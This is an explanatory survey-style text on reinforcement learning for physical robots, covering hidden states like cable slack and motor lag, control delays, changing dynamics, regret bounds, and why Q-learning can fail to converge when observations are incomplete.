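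Heart catheters have the same problem. *Shaft-Configuration-Adaptive Catheter Tip Position Estimation via Motor-History Conditioned Residual Learning* (Zhang, Yip and colleagues, 2026) estimates the position of a catheter's tip after first sweeping it in eight directions. A network condenses the motors' response to the sweep into a short description of how the shaft is bent, which then stays fixed, while a recurrent network keeps track of the tip's recent movements. In bench tests with four catheters and 16 bent shapes, the average error was 3.3 mm, compared with 8.1 mm for a standard geometric model and 7.0 mm for a more flexible one, so most of the improvement came from the network that uses the motors' history. The initial sweep still needs an external tracking system to fit the geometric model.

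Hysteresis also occurs in robots without cables. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Hysteresis-Aware Neural Network Modeling and Whole-Body Reinforcement Learning Control of Soft Robots*, built a 70 mm silicone surgical arm that bends when air fills its three chambers. The tip's position at a given pressure differed by up to 3.4% of the arm's length, or about 2.4 mm, depending on whether the pressure had been rising or falling. They added one input per chamber to their model of the arm, set to +1 or −1 to show which way that chamber's pressure was changing. With these inputs, the model's lowest mean squared error fell from 0.39 to 0.07.

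The team trained a reinforcement learning policy with PPO in a simulation based on the improved model, and included the pressure directions in the policy's state. The physical arm then followed a square with an average error of 0.126 mm and a circle with 0.250 mm, compared with 0.010 and 0.044 mm in simulation, so the model still missed some of the arm's behavior. This is probably partly because the team waited three seconds after each pressure change before recording data, which leaves out how the arm behaves while it is still moving. The direction of pressure change also does not show how far the pressure has moved since it last reversed.

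### Motor lag

Walking robots usually have encoders at their joints, but their motors have hidden states. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, drives each of its 12 joints through a spring. The policy sends a target angle, a built-in controller converts the difference between the target and actual angles into a motor command, and the motor loads the spring, which turns the joint. Each stage takes time, so the same joint angle and target can produce different torques, depending on the motor's speed and the controller's recent commands.

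In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) could not measure these internal states directly, so they trained a small neural network to predict the torque from recent history. Its inputs are the joint's speed and position error (the gap between actual and target angle), each taken now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago. The past errors show what the controller has been responding to, and the speeds show how the joint has moved. The history has to cover all the communication delays plus the motor's response time, but if it is too long, the network fits accidental patterns in the data.

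Collecting the data took less than four minutes because all 12 joints could be recorded simultaneously. On new data from the same procedure, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-meters, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that produces any torque instantly. While the robot walked under its learned policies, the network's error was 0.97 and the ideal model's was 5.74.

The choice of motor model decided whether the robot could walk. The team trained policies in simulation with three models of the motors and kept the rest of the training the same. With the ideal motor, the physical robot fell before completing a single step. It also fell with a detailed physical model that engineers had tuned for more than a week. With the learned model, it walked for five minutes without a failure, and a policy trained for speed reached 1.5 m/s, 25% above the robot's previous record. The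 physical model failed even though it included several sources of delay, so the simulated memory of the past had to match the real motor.

The policies kept working for more than three months, even after the team fitted a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. An approximate account of the hidden state can therefore be good enough for walking, where the policy gets new measurements many times a second and can correct its mistakes.

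### Delay

Cameras take time to deliver images, policies take time to compute actions, and commands take time to reach the motors. If these delays add up to 100 milliseconds, a robot driving at 1 m/s moves 10 cm before its action takes effect, and a person walking toward it at 1.4 m/s covers another 14 cm. Remote control makes the delay longer. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) describes tests on a physical robot with total delays of 170 to 290 milliseconds.

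The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes delayed observation as a form of partial observability. With a delay of $d$ steps, the robot receives the state from $d$ steps ago instead of the present one. Suppose each command moves a cart 10 cm forward or back, and the latest position reading, 2.0 m, is two steps old. The cart is now at 2.2 m if it has since received two forward commands, or at 1.8 m if it has received two backward ones. The reading is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

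The standard repair is to add the pending actions to the state:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\ a_{t-d},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1})$$

*Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) credits Walsh and colleagues (2009) with an early version of this method. The method works because the robot knows exactly which commands it sent. The old state and these commands together determine the probability of each possible present state, so anything earlier adds no information.

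Adding the pending actions to the state makes the set of states much larger. With five possible actions and a delay of two steps, each original state has $5^2 = 25$ possible lists of pending actions, so 100 states become 2,500. A robot that issues 100 commands a second with a delay of 100 milliseconds has ten pending actions, which, with the same five choices, multiplies the number of states by almost 10 million. A neural network does not need a separate entry for each combination, but it still has to learn how the pending actions change the situation.

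*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) describes two alternatives. Memoryless methods ignore the pending actions and act on the old observation, which is simple and sometimes works well. Model-based methods use the pending actions to predict the present state, then act on the prediction. This keeps the policy's input small, but a single prediction can mislead. For example, if a person ahead is equally likely to step left or right, the average prediction wrongly puts them in the middle.

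Restoring the Markov property does not remove the delay, and Liotet proved that longer delays lower the best return any policy can achieve. The robot may calculate the exact probabilities of where a pedestrian is now, but it still has to act before it observes which way the pedestrian went.

### Random delays

Delays often vary from one message to the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2020) reports this variation on a WiFi link between a computer and a flying robot. Adding a list of pending actions to the state can still restore the Markov property if the list is long enough to cover the largest possible delay. The paper's method also adds the current delays to the state, so that the policy can account for how old its observation is and which commands have probably taken effect.

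In simulations with delays, soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, had close to random results when it received only the delayed observations. Adding the actions and delays to its input made learning possible, but it was still harder than without delays because the reward for an action arrives several steps later.

The replay buffer also causes a problem because its stored lists of pending actions came from older policies. The team's own algorithm replaces them with actions the current policy would choose. Because an action cannot affect observations before it takes effect, the algorithm can still use the recorded observations and rewards for as long as the replaced actions could not have influenced them. The algorithm performed significantly better than SAC with the same inputs.

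Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), a robot that receives the third observation before the second sets the third aside until it has received and used the second. This keeps the state well defined, but the robot sometimes acts on an old observation even though it has received a newer one.

### The world moves while the policy computes

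A simulator normally pauses while the policy chooses an action, but the real world keeps changing. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) models this by giving the policy exactly one time step to compute. During that step, the robot carries out its previous action, so the state must also include that action. This is equivalent to a constant delay of one step.

Even this short delay made SAC perform worse on simulated control tasks. The delay makes each action affect the physical state one step later, so the algorithm needs two value updates to learn what took one without it.

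The time a policy takes to compute an action depends heavily on its size. ANYmal's policy takes 25 microseconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 0.025 mm. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One of these, π0, takes about 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and others take more than 300.

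These models usually produce several actions at once, and can compute the next group while the robot carries out the current one. Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, found that standard reinforcement learning fails here because the model computes each new group from an outdated observation. Their remedy is a small policy that steers the large model. This policy receives the actions the robot will carry out during the computation, plus a newer observation taken partway through.

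The small policy can use a newer observation because π0 spends about two thirds of its time processing images and language before the steering happens. That observation is roughly a third as old as π0's. In three tasks on a physical two-armed robot, the method improved the large model's performance where both the standard approach and pausing between groups of actions failed. The paper calls the resulting state nearly Markovian, rather than fully, because something can still change after the newer observation.

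Another option is to run several copies of a slow policy with staggered starts. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) developed this for large networks playing Game Boy games in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*. If a policy takes 300 milliseconds to choose an action and the robot needs one every 50 milliseconds, six copies can supply one at every step, but each action is still based on information 300 milliseconds old.

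They also showed how the unavoidable cost of this delay depends on the predictability of the world. In the worst case, the loss per decision grows at least in proportion to

$$1 - p^{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of steps the computation takes and $p$ is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. If the world is fully predictable, $p$ is 1 and the loss is zero. For six steps, the expression is 0.06 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.26 when $p$ is 0.95. A slow policy may therefore be adequate for moving boxes in an empty warehouse but not for driving through a crowd.

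### What a short history can restore

Delay is the only one of these hidden states that a short history can restore exactly. This works only if the last measurement was a complete state and the delay has a known maximum. Random delays also require time stamps. If a message can be late by any amount, or never arrive, no fixed-length list of actions is always long enough.

A motor command's influence on torque fades with time, so a short history can approximately capture the effect of motor lag. Suppose this influence falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 10 milliseconds. After 20 milliseconds, 14% remains, and after 50, less than 1%. A network that receives only recent position errors and speeds always lacks some information about the small influence of earlier commands, but a slightly longer window makes that missing part much smaller.

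Slack does not fade. While a cable is slack, the joint's position depends on where the motor last reversed direction, even if that was minutes ago. If the robot holds still for longer than its window, the reversal drops out of the history. A better method is to store one number, the estimated joint angle $j$, and update it whenever the motor angle $m$ changes. For the joint with 2° of slack on either side, the rule is

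$$j_t = \min\big(\max(j_{t-1},\ m_t - 2),\ m_t + 2\big)$$

This rule keeps the previous joint angle unless the motor has moved far enough to push or pull the joint. For this idealized joint, the rule is exact however long the robot waits. A recurrent network can learn something similar. If the starting angle is unknown, the robot can turn the motor 4° in one direction, which takes up all the slack, so the motor's position then gives the joint angle.

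On a real instrument, even this rule is only approximate. The slack depends on the load and the shape of the tube, and the robot can estimate it only by moving and observing the response. The slack can also change during an operation. Park, Jang and colleagues note that prolonged use may loosen the cables of their flexible instrument, and that their training data did not include loosened cables.

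## Non-stationarity: when the dynamics themselves change

A cable that loosens during an operation changes how the instrument responds to every later command. A non-stationary Markov decision process describes such changes by giving the transition probabilities a time index, so $p$ becomes $p_t$.

In a non-stationary Markov decision process, the sets of states and actions stay the same while the dynamics change. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) allows the transition probabilities $p_t$ to differ at every step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) describes a series of ordinary Markov decision processes that replace one another at moments called changepoints. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) uses "non-stationarity" more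 broadly to also cover changes in observations, goals and constraints, so a scratched camera lens would qualify even if the robot moved exactly as before.

### Still Markov until the context is hidden

The time index breaks stationarity but leaves the Markov property intact, as with the floor that dries on a fixed schedule. The Markov property fails when something random that the robot cannot observe drives the change. This hidden context $c_t$ might be friction, payload or wear, and it sets the dynamics at each moment:

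$$p_t(s', r \mid s, a) = p(s', r \mid s, a, c_t)$$

Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 10% of commands when the floor is dry and on 50% when it is wet. The robot cannot tell whether the floor is wet, and both conditions are equally likely, so it should expect a slip with probability 0.3. If the wheels slip, the probability of a wet floor rises to 0.83 and the probability of another slip to 0.43. If they grip, the probability of a slip next time falls to 0.24. The last attempt therefore helps predict the next one, even when the robot's position and command are known. A moisture sensor would restore the Markov property.

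A hidden context can also make fixed rules appear to change, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. If a floor gets wet and dries with constant probabilities, the rules never change. But a robot that cannot tell whether the floor is wet may find that it slips one time in ten in the morning and one time in two in the afternoon.

### Kinds of change

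Wear usually causes slow drift. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) imitated this drift in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* by gradually lowering the maximum throttle of a radio-controlled race car that was learning to park. The best policy changed with the dynamics, from sliding into place at full power to parking like an ordinary car at lower power.

When a walking robot breaks a leg, its gait may work at one step and fail at the next. Such an abrupt failure can still have a gradual cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (Chandak, 2022) gives the example of a motor that degrades without affecting performance until it breaks down, so the breakdown cannot be predicted from past performance.

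Changes in terrain often recur. A robot that walks from gravel to grass and back can reuse what it learned on the first stretch of gravel if it has retained it. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models such changes as a hidden parameter that drifts gradually and may return to earlier values.

The robot's own actions can also change its dynamics, as when hard running wears a motor. Chandak calls this active non-stationarity. Passive non-stationarity comes only from outside the robot, as when rain falls on a path. Hybrid non-stationarity has both sources, as when a tire wears with use and hardens with age. All three terms come from an earlier survey by Khetarpal and colleagues.

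Chandak's example of active change is a robot that does a task once a day, earning 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs. Running wears out the motors and slightly lowers all later rewards. Suppose each day of running costs 1% of every later reward. Over 100 days:

| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Run every day | 634 |
| Walk every day | 800 |
| Walk for 77 days, then run for 23 | 822 |

On any given day, running yields 25% more reward than walking. A learning method that assumes the robot's actions don't cause the wear will therefore learn to run every day, and the damage will build up.

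### The gap between simulator and reality

A physical robot's dynamics differ from those of the simulator where its policy was trained, but that difference may be constant. A simulator with the wrong motor model is wrong in the same way every day, so engineers can correct it once, as Hwangbo and colleagues did for ANYmal's motors. In contrast, the RAVEN-II surgical robot's errors grew again in the hours after calibration.

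Engineers can tell a constant simulator error from a change in the robot by repeating the same test movements weeks later. If the error is the same, all the data from the physical robot remain useful. If it has grown, the robot has changed, and the older data are partly out of date. Both problems can occur together, since a simulator matched to a new robot will become less accurate as the robot wears.

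### Is it only partial observability?

If a hidden variable drives the change, non-stationarity may be just another case of partial observability. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, describe changing rewards this way, because the agent cannot see what makes them change. The argument needs three premises:

1. A hidden variable, the context, accounts for every change in the dynamics.
2. The context follows fixed rules of its own.
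3. The robot's experience covers those rules.

If all three hold, the state and the context together form an ordinary, stationary POMDP:

$$\Pr(s', c' \mid s, c, a) = p(s' \mid s, a, c)\; q(c' \mid c, s, a)$$

Here $q$ describes how the context changes. A robot that has learned $p$ and $q$ needs only enough memory to maintain a belief about the context, and it never has to learn again. This is also true for active change, because $q$ can depend on the robot's actions. For the running robot, the context is motor wear, and a planner given $q$ would find the 822-point plan.

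A context variable is useful to a learner only if the same or similar values recur. Clock time can always account for changes in the dynamics, but it never repeats.

Friction and wear follow physical laws, so they plausibly change according to fixed rules, but this is less plausible when a hospital changes its floor polish or a technician fits a different motor. One could add the hospital's purchasing decisions to the context, then whatever influences those, and so on until the rules might be fixed, but no robot could learn them all.

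Even under fixed rules, the robot may not get the repetition it needs. Chandak notes that methods for learning in POMDPs usually rely on fresh attempts from the same distribution of starting conditions, or on a process that settles into a stable long-run pattern. A gear that only wears down provides neither. Seeing the whole state would not solve this. A robot with a gauge that read "37% worn" would know exactly how worn its gears were, but if it had never walked with gears in that condition, it would still have to learn how.

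The premise about experience is the weakest because a change can happen just once, without ever having occurred in training. Suppose the robot on the wet or dry floor loses power to its wheels, so every command fails. It has learned about only those two contexts, and a failed command is five times as likely on a wet floor as on a dry one. After ten failures, the odds favor a wet floor by almost ten million to one. The robot is now nearly certain of the wrong explanation, and further failures make it more certain. It still expects its next command to have a 50% chance of working.

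The robot could notice that ten failures in a row are unlikely even on a wet floor, where the probability is about one in a thousand. It would then know that something was wrong, but not what to do about it. To act well, it would need either a policy that happens to work in the new situation or further learning.

An existing policy sometimes still works after the dynamics change. The Lite3 carried much heavier loads than any in its training, and in simulations by Jeen and colleagues, memory helped agents handle unfamiliar mass and damping. A robot trained with weakened motors might therefore still work with a dead one. A broken leg is probably harder, because the robot may need a different gait rather than more force.

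The reduction to partial observability is therefore convincing for changes that recur or resemble those in training. For a new kind of change, it describes the problem correctly but gives the robot no way to solve it from memory alone.

### Continual learning as a separate problem

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define continual problems in terms of learning rather than hidden variables. A problem is continual if "the best agents never stop learning". To make this precise, they choose a set of basic behaviors, such as all the policies a particular neural network can represent, and describe an agent as switching among them in response to experience. The agent has stopped learning once it settles on one of them forever. The problem is continual, relative to that set, if none of the best agents ever settles.

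In their example, a world switches among ten sets of rules, with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent sees its position but not which rules are in force. Each set of rules has a different best policy, so any agent that settles on one policy will be wrong after the next switch. In their tests, Q-learning earned more reward with a constant learning rate of 0.1 than with a rate that shrinks to zero, as is usual in stationary problems.

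The learning rate determines how long old experience influences an estimate. With a constant rate of 0.1, an estimate moves 90% of the way to a new value in 22 updates. If the rate is instead $1/n$ at the $n$th update, the estimate is an average of everything so far, so after 1,000 updates under the old dynamics it needs another 9,000 to move as far.

A defender of the reduction could answer that an agent with enough memory would learn the ten sets of rules once, then infer from recent events which set applied. It would follow one fixed policy that takes the history as input. If the set of basic behaviors included that policy, the agent would have stopped learning, and the problem would no longer be continual. Abel and colleagues accept that whether a problem is continual depends on the chosen set, and prove that a different choice can almost always make a continual problem non-continual.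 They argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because computing power and memory limit which behaviors an agent can represent.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether an agent can hold a policy for every context it will meet. Tang and colleagues follow the "big world hypothesis" that it cannot, because the environment is so much larger than the agent. They tested agents with a narrow view in a grid world, where the agents collected mushrooms whose value could change. Adding memory helped more than techniques meant to preserve a network's ability to learn, which supports the partial observability view. But the agents with memory also kept learning throughout, and they still did worse than the search methods used for comparison. A robot with a long working life will probably need both memory and continued learning.

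### Measuring the change and the loss

Theorists measure how much an environment changes with a variation budget. Cheung and colleagues define one for the transition probabilities,

$$B_p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \lVert p_{t+1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - p_t(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

and a similar one, $B_r$, for the rewards. At each step, the formula takes the state and action whose probabilities changed most, and adds that change to the total. If a floor goes from dry to wet, the probability of slipping rises by 0.4 and the probability of gripping falls by 0.4, so the change uses 0.8 of the budget.

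The total is the same whether the floor gets wet over an hour or in a second, although a learner could follow the slow change much more easily. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) therefore measures accumulated drift, changes in the rate of drift and sudden switches separately. The budget also counts every repeated change. A floor that switches between dry and wet 100 times uses 80, even though the robot has only two conditions to learn.

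Regret measures the reward a learner loses by not knowing the best policy in advance. In a stationary problem, the natural comparison is with the best single policy, and the difference in total reward is the static regret. When conditions change, a learner can have zero static regret and still perform poorly. Suppose a robot spends 500 steps on hard floor and 500 on sand. Its fast gait earns 1 per step on hard floor and nothing on sand, while its careful gait earns 0.6 per step on both. The careful gait is the best single gait, with a total of 600, so a robot that always uses it has zero static regret, but switching gaits would have earned 800. A robot that earned 700 would have a static regret of −100, even though it earned 100 less than it could have.

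Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best policy for each moment:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \rho_t^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t, a_t)] \big)$$

Here $\rho_t^*$ is the highest average reward the robot could earn if the dynamics at time $t$ lasted forever. In the example, the careful robot has a dynamic regret of 200.

Dynamic regret fails as a measure when the robot causes the change. The robot that runs every day has zero dynamic regret, because running is always the best choice given that day's motors. The robot that walks every day has a regret of 200 but earns 166 more reward. Cheung and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the dynamics change independently of the policy, so their guarantee covers only passive change.

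### What the regret bounds promise

Cheung and colleagues proved that the dynamic regret of their algorithm grows no faster than

$$T^{3/4}\,\sqrt{A}\; S^{2/3}\, D_{\max}\, (B_r + B_p)^{1/4}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $T$ is the number of steps. $D_{\max}$ limits how long the robot needs, on average, to get from any state to any other when it takes the best route. If the total change stays fixed, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero, halving each time the number of steps grows sixteenfold. If the change keeps pace with time, the bound on the average loss never shrinks.

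The algorithm estimates the dynamics from recent data only, then plans for the most favorable dynamics consistent with that data. This is not enough by itself, because data from different moments can combine into an estimate in which some states seem almost unreachable, even though the robot could have reached them easily at every moment. To fix this, the algorithm considers a wider range of possible dynamics. A second version has the same guarantee without knowing the variation budget in advance.

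With 100 states, 5 actions, a $D_{\max}$ of 10 and a total budget of 1, and ignoring the omitted factors, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 54 billion steps. A robot that issues 100 commands a second would need about 17 years to take that many steps. The bound also assumes that every state stays reachable, which is a strong assumption because a robot that falls over may be unable to get up.

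Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, improved the growth rate. Their method, MASTER, runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over different lengths of time and restarts when it detects a change. Its dynamic regret grows no faster than the smaller of

$$\sqrt{LT} \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta^{1/3} T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}$$

again without the constant and logarithmic factors. $T$ now counts rounds, such as separate attempts at a task, $L$ is the number of stretches between changes, and $\Delta$ is the total amount of change. For a million rounds with ten stretches, the first expression gives about 3,200, or 0.3% of the maximum reward. No algorithm can achieve a better growth rate in general, and MASTER does not need to know $L$ or $\Delta$. For tasks that continue without separate attempts, it needs extra information, such as a limit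 on $D_{\max}$, to do as well.

The factors omitted from MASTER's regret bound are very large. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculated them and proved that MASTER's change detector cannot trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds, or about 390 years at ten seconds per round. For runs of up to 400 trillion rounds, the bound is larger than the worst possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. In their simulations of simple single-state problems, methods with standard change detectors consistently outperformed MASTER.

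Gerogiannis and colleagues also point out that if the environment keeps changing by at least some minimum amount, even the best possible regret grows in proportion to time. One-way wear may avoid this, because a slip probability that only rises can use at most 2 of the budget, while a floor that keeps alternating between wet and dry has no such limit. The bounds are therefore weakest for recurring change, the kind a robot with memory may handle best.

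Most robots also have continuous states, such as joint angles, which an algorithm cannot list one by one. Iten and colleagues proved a bound for this case that guarantees the average loss shrinks toward zero if the total change grows slowly enough, for example like the logarithm of the number of attempts.

### Keeping values up to date

A robot that knows exactly what has changed may still need a lot of computation to work out how to act. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) start with a solved Markov decision process. They change one action in one state by moving some probability from one possible next state to another. The task is to update the estimated value of the starting state.

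They proved that, in the worst case, the average time per update is nearly proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps in the task. With a million states, five actions and 100 steps, that is about 500 million operations for each small change. The proof assumes a widely accepted conjecture that no general method for a standard logic problem is much faster than trying every combination. The result holds even when the algorithm only has to tell whether the best policy earns at least a quarter of the maximum reward or at most a hundredth.

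Small changes can take so much work to account for because their effects spread. If one stretch of corridor becomes slippery, every route through it loses value, which may change the best action in rooms far away. This is a worst case, and many changes in a robot's world have only local effects. Papadimitriou and Peng treat the result as a warning and suggest that starting again may sometimes be better than updating the old solution.

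Updating for a new action is much easier, and the time it takes need not grow with the number of states. This is probably because a new action cannot lower the best achievable values, since the robot can ignore it. Giving a robot a new gripper adds actions, while wear changes the ones it already has.

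## What the failures do to training, and how to detect them

When observations hide part of the state, what a robot learns about an action depends on how it behaved while collecting the data. In the two identical rooms, this can keep Q-learning from settling on any policy.

### Q-learning in the two rooms

Suppose the robot explores by flipping a coin at every step to choose between $a$ and $b$. It spends half its time in each room, so each action earns +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Q-learning settles on a value of 0 for both actions, which is the correct value of continuing to flip the coin. But the usual next step is to stop exploring and always take the action with the highest value. Here the two are tied, and either choice is bad. Always taking $a$ earns −8, and always taking $b$ earns −10.

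Collecting new data does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot now prefers $a$ but still tries $b$ one time in ten. Action $a$ always leaves it in room 2, so it spends 90% of its time there, where $a$ earns −1 and $b$ earns +1. Averaged over both rooms, $a$ earns −0.8 and $b$ earns +0.8. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning's estimates become 6.4 for $a$ and 8 for $b$, so the robot switches to $b$. It then spends 90% of its time in room 1, the estimates swap, and the robot switches back, so its preferred action changes with every new batch of data.

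The estimates are also much too high. A robot that prefers $a$ in this way has an average return of −6.4. The estimate of 8 assumes that the robot could get a reward of 0.8 per step by choosing $b$, but $b$ gives a high reward only while the robot rarely chooses it.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) gives the general equation for what Q-learning learns when the robot explores with a fixed random policy. For an observation $o$, it is

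$$Q(o,a) = \bar r(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} \bar p(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(o',a')$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ are the average reward and transition probabilities over the hidden situations that produce $o$, weighted by how often the robot encounters each one. The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation of an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the averages change whenever the robot's behavior changes.

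### Missing fixed points

A fixed point is a set of estimates that stays the same when the robot acts on it and learns from the results. In the two rooms, a robot that takes its preferred action nine times in ten has no fixed point. Perkins and Precup explain in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* that this is because the robot's behavior changes abruptly. A tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can reverse which action the robot prefers, which changes where it spends its time and therefore what it learns next.

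Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, proved that a fixed point always exists if the action probabilities change continuously with the estimates. One such rule is softmax, which in the two rooms chooses $a$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(a) - Q(b))/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the robot favors the action it estimates to be better. If the robot chooses $a$ with probability $p$, the estimates it learns differ by $Q(a) - Q(b) = 2 - 4p$. Only $p = 0.5$ satisfies both equations, so the fixed point is the coin flip. Its return of 0 is much better than −8 but far below the 10 that a robot with memory can achieve.

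The robot may never reach the fixed point, though. Suppose it starts with $p = 0.9$ and learns fully from each batch of data before changing its policy. At a temperature of 2, $p$ goes to 0.31, 0.59, 0.45 and continues toward 0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, $p$ goes to 0.04, 0.98, 0.02 and keeps alternating between values near 0 and 1.

Perkins and Precup proved that a batch method of this kind converges if the policy is not too sensitive to changes in the estimates and every action keeps some minimum probability. Their method uses Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the robot takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. They note that a policy with such low sensitivity cannot strongly favor an action even when the robot has correctly learned that the action is better.

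Experiments in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) show the same dependence on temperature. In a small test problem, Sarsa's estimates kept flipping at a temperature of 0.01, but the flipping stopped when all rewards were a tenth as large, because a temperature is high or low only relative to the rewards. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) points out that even a continuous rule can have several fixed points, so what the robot ends up learning may depend on its initial estimates.

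The robot in that test problem could observe the whole state, but its value function was too simple to give every state its own value, and this caused the flipping. Full sensing is therefore not enough to prevent flipping if the network treats different states alike.

### When Q-learning still converges

Q-learning settles if the robot's behavior stays fixed while it learns. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) describes a 1994 proof of this for a robot that treats its latest observation as the state. The proof assumes that the robot explores randomly, with some probability of taking every action, and that the hidden state has a single long-run pattern under that exploration. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) proves a similar result for the simpler task of estimating the value of one fixed policy.

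Convergence alone is weak evidence that the result is good, since Q-learning also converges in the two rooms under the coin flip. According to *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022), the limit is optimal if histories the robot treats as the same have the same best achievable value for each action. For example, if two identical corridors are equally far from the charger and the same turn leads there, a robot can confuse them without doing any worse. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends this result to environments with infinitely many hidden states. The two rooms violate the condition because the best action in one is the worst in the other.

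*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) explains that Q-learning can also learn a near-optimal policy from a window of recent observations if older observations soon stop affecting the belief about the hidden state. Motor lag plausibly meets this condition, but cable slack does not.

Most practical algorithms act with a policy that they improve as they learn, because random exploration rarely keeps a walking robot upright long enough for it to learn to walk. The proofs assume fixed behavior, so they don't cover the way most robots train.

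### Bootstrapping less

Some of the training problems come from bootstrapping. Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, gives an example that can be pictured as a robot at a junction between two routes. The long route goes through a hallway to a door with a reward of 1 behind it. The short route goes directly to an identical door with a reward of −1 behind it. With a discount of 0.9, the long route has a return of 0.81 and the short route has a return of −0.9.

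Q-learning keeps one value for both doors. If the robot takes the long route nine times in ten, this value settles at 0.8. The long route then seems worth $0.9^2 \times 0.8 = 0.65$ and the short one $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, because the short one reaches "the door" one step sooner. The robot switches to the short route. The door's value then drops to −0.8, the short route looks worse, and the robot switches back.

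Averaging complete returns avoids this, since every trip on the short route ends with −0.9. A multi-step return is a compromise that adds up several observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(o_{t+n}, a')$$

At the junction, $n = 2$ is enough because two steps cover the whole short route, so its estimate is −0.9 regardless of the door's value. The long route's estimate is never below −0.65, so the robot settles on the long route.

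In the two rooms, longer returns make the flipping worse. When the robot prefers $a$, the estimated value of $b$ is higher than that of $a$ by 1.6 with one-step learning and by 3.04 with complete returns. The complete return correctly shows that taking $b$ once and then returning to $a$ would help, but the robot cannot do this because it sees the same thing at every step and will choose $b$ again.

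Perkins proved that Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that averages returns of different lengths, can fail to settle at any value of λ, from 0 (one-step returns) to 1 (complete returns). In the example, the robot makes two choices in a row in places that look alike, and earns most if the choices differ. If it usually chooses one action, the other looks better. This disproved a conjecture that Sarsa(λ) would always settle if λ were close enough to 1.

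Perkins's remedy was to redefine the value of an action as the return the robot gets if it takes that action every time it receives a given observation. A policy is then stable exactly when no change to the action for a single observation would improve it. In the two rooms, $a$ has a value of −8 and the other action has a value of −10, so the robot settles on $a$. The flipping stops, but the return is still poor because the robot has no memory.

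Perkins tested the method in a maze of 11 squares, where the robot could sense only whether the squares to its left and right were open. Without memory, all 100 runs settled within 4,551 attempts on a policy with a return of 0.24. When the policy also used the previous observation, 75 runs reached 0.62 and the other 25 reached 0.30, but the last run to settle took 3.6 million attempts. The average return was close to its final level after 10,000 attempts, so later attempts added little reward.

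Longer returns often work well in practice, despite the counterexamples. Loch's *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies* discusses early experiments in which Sarsa(λ) did well on partially observed problems. Meng, Gorbet and colleagues found a similar effect with neural networks in *Experimental Study on The Effect of Multi-step Deep Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2022). On a simulated two-legged walker with perfect sensors, PPO did worse than SAC and TD3, another algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. When the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sensor readings, SAC and TD3 did much worse than PPO.

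PPO's advantage under partial observability could come from its multi-step returns, since standard SAC and TD3 bootstrap after one step, or from its more cautious policy updates. When SAC and TD3 were given multi-step returns to test the first explanation, both became more robust to partial observability. This suggests that multi-step returns account for at least part of PPO's advantage.

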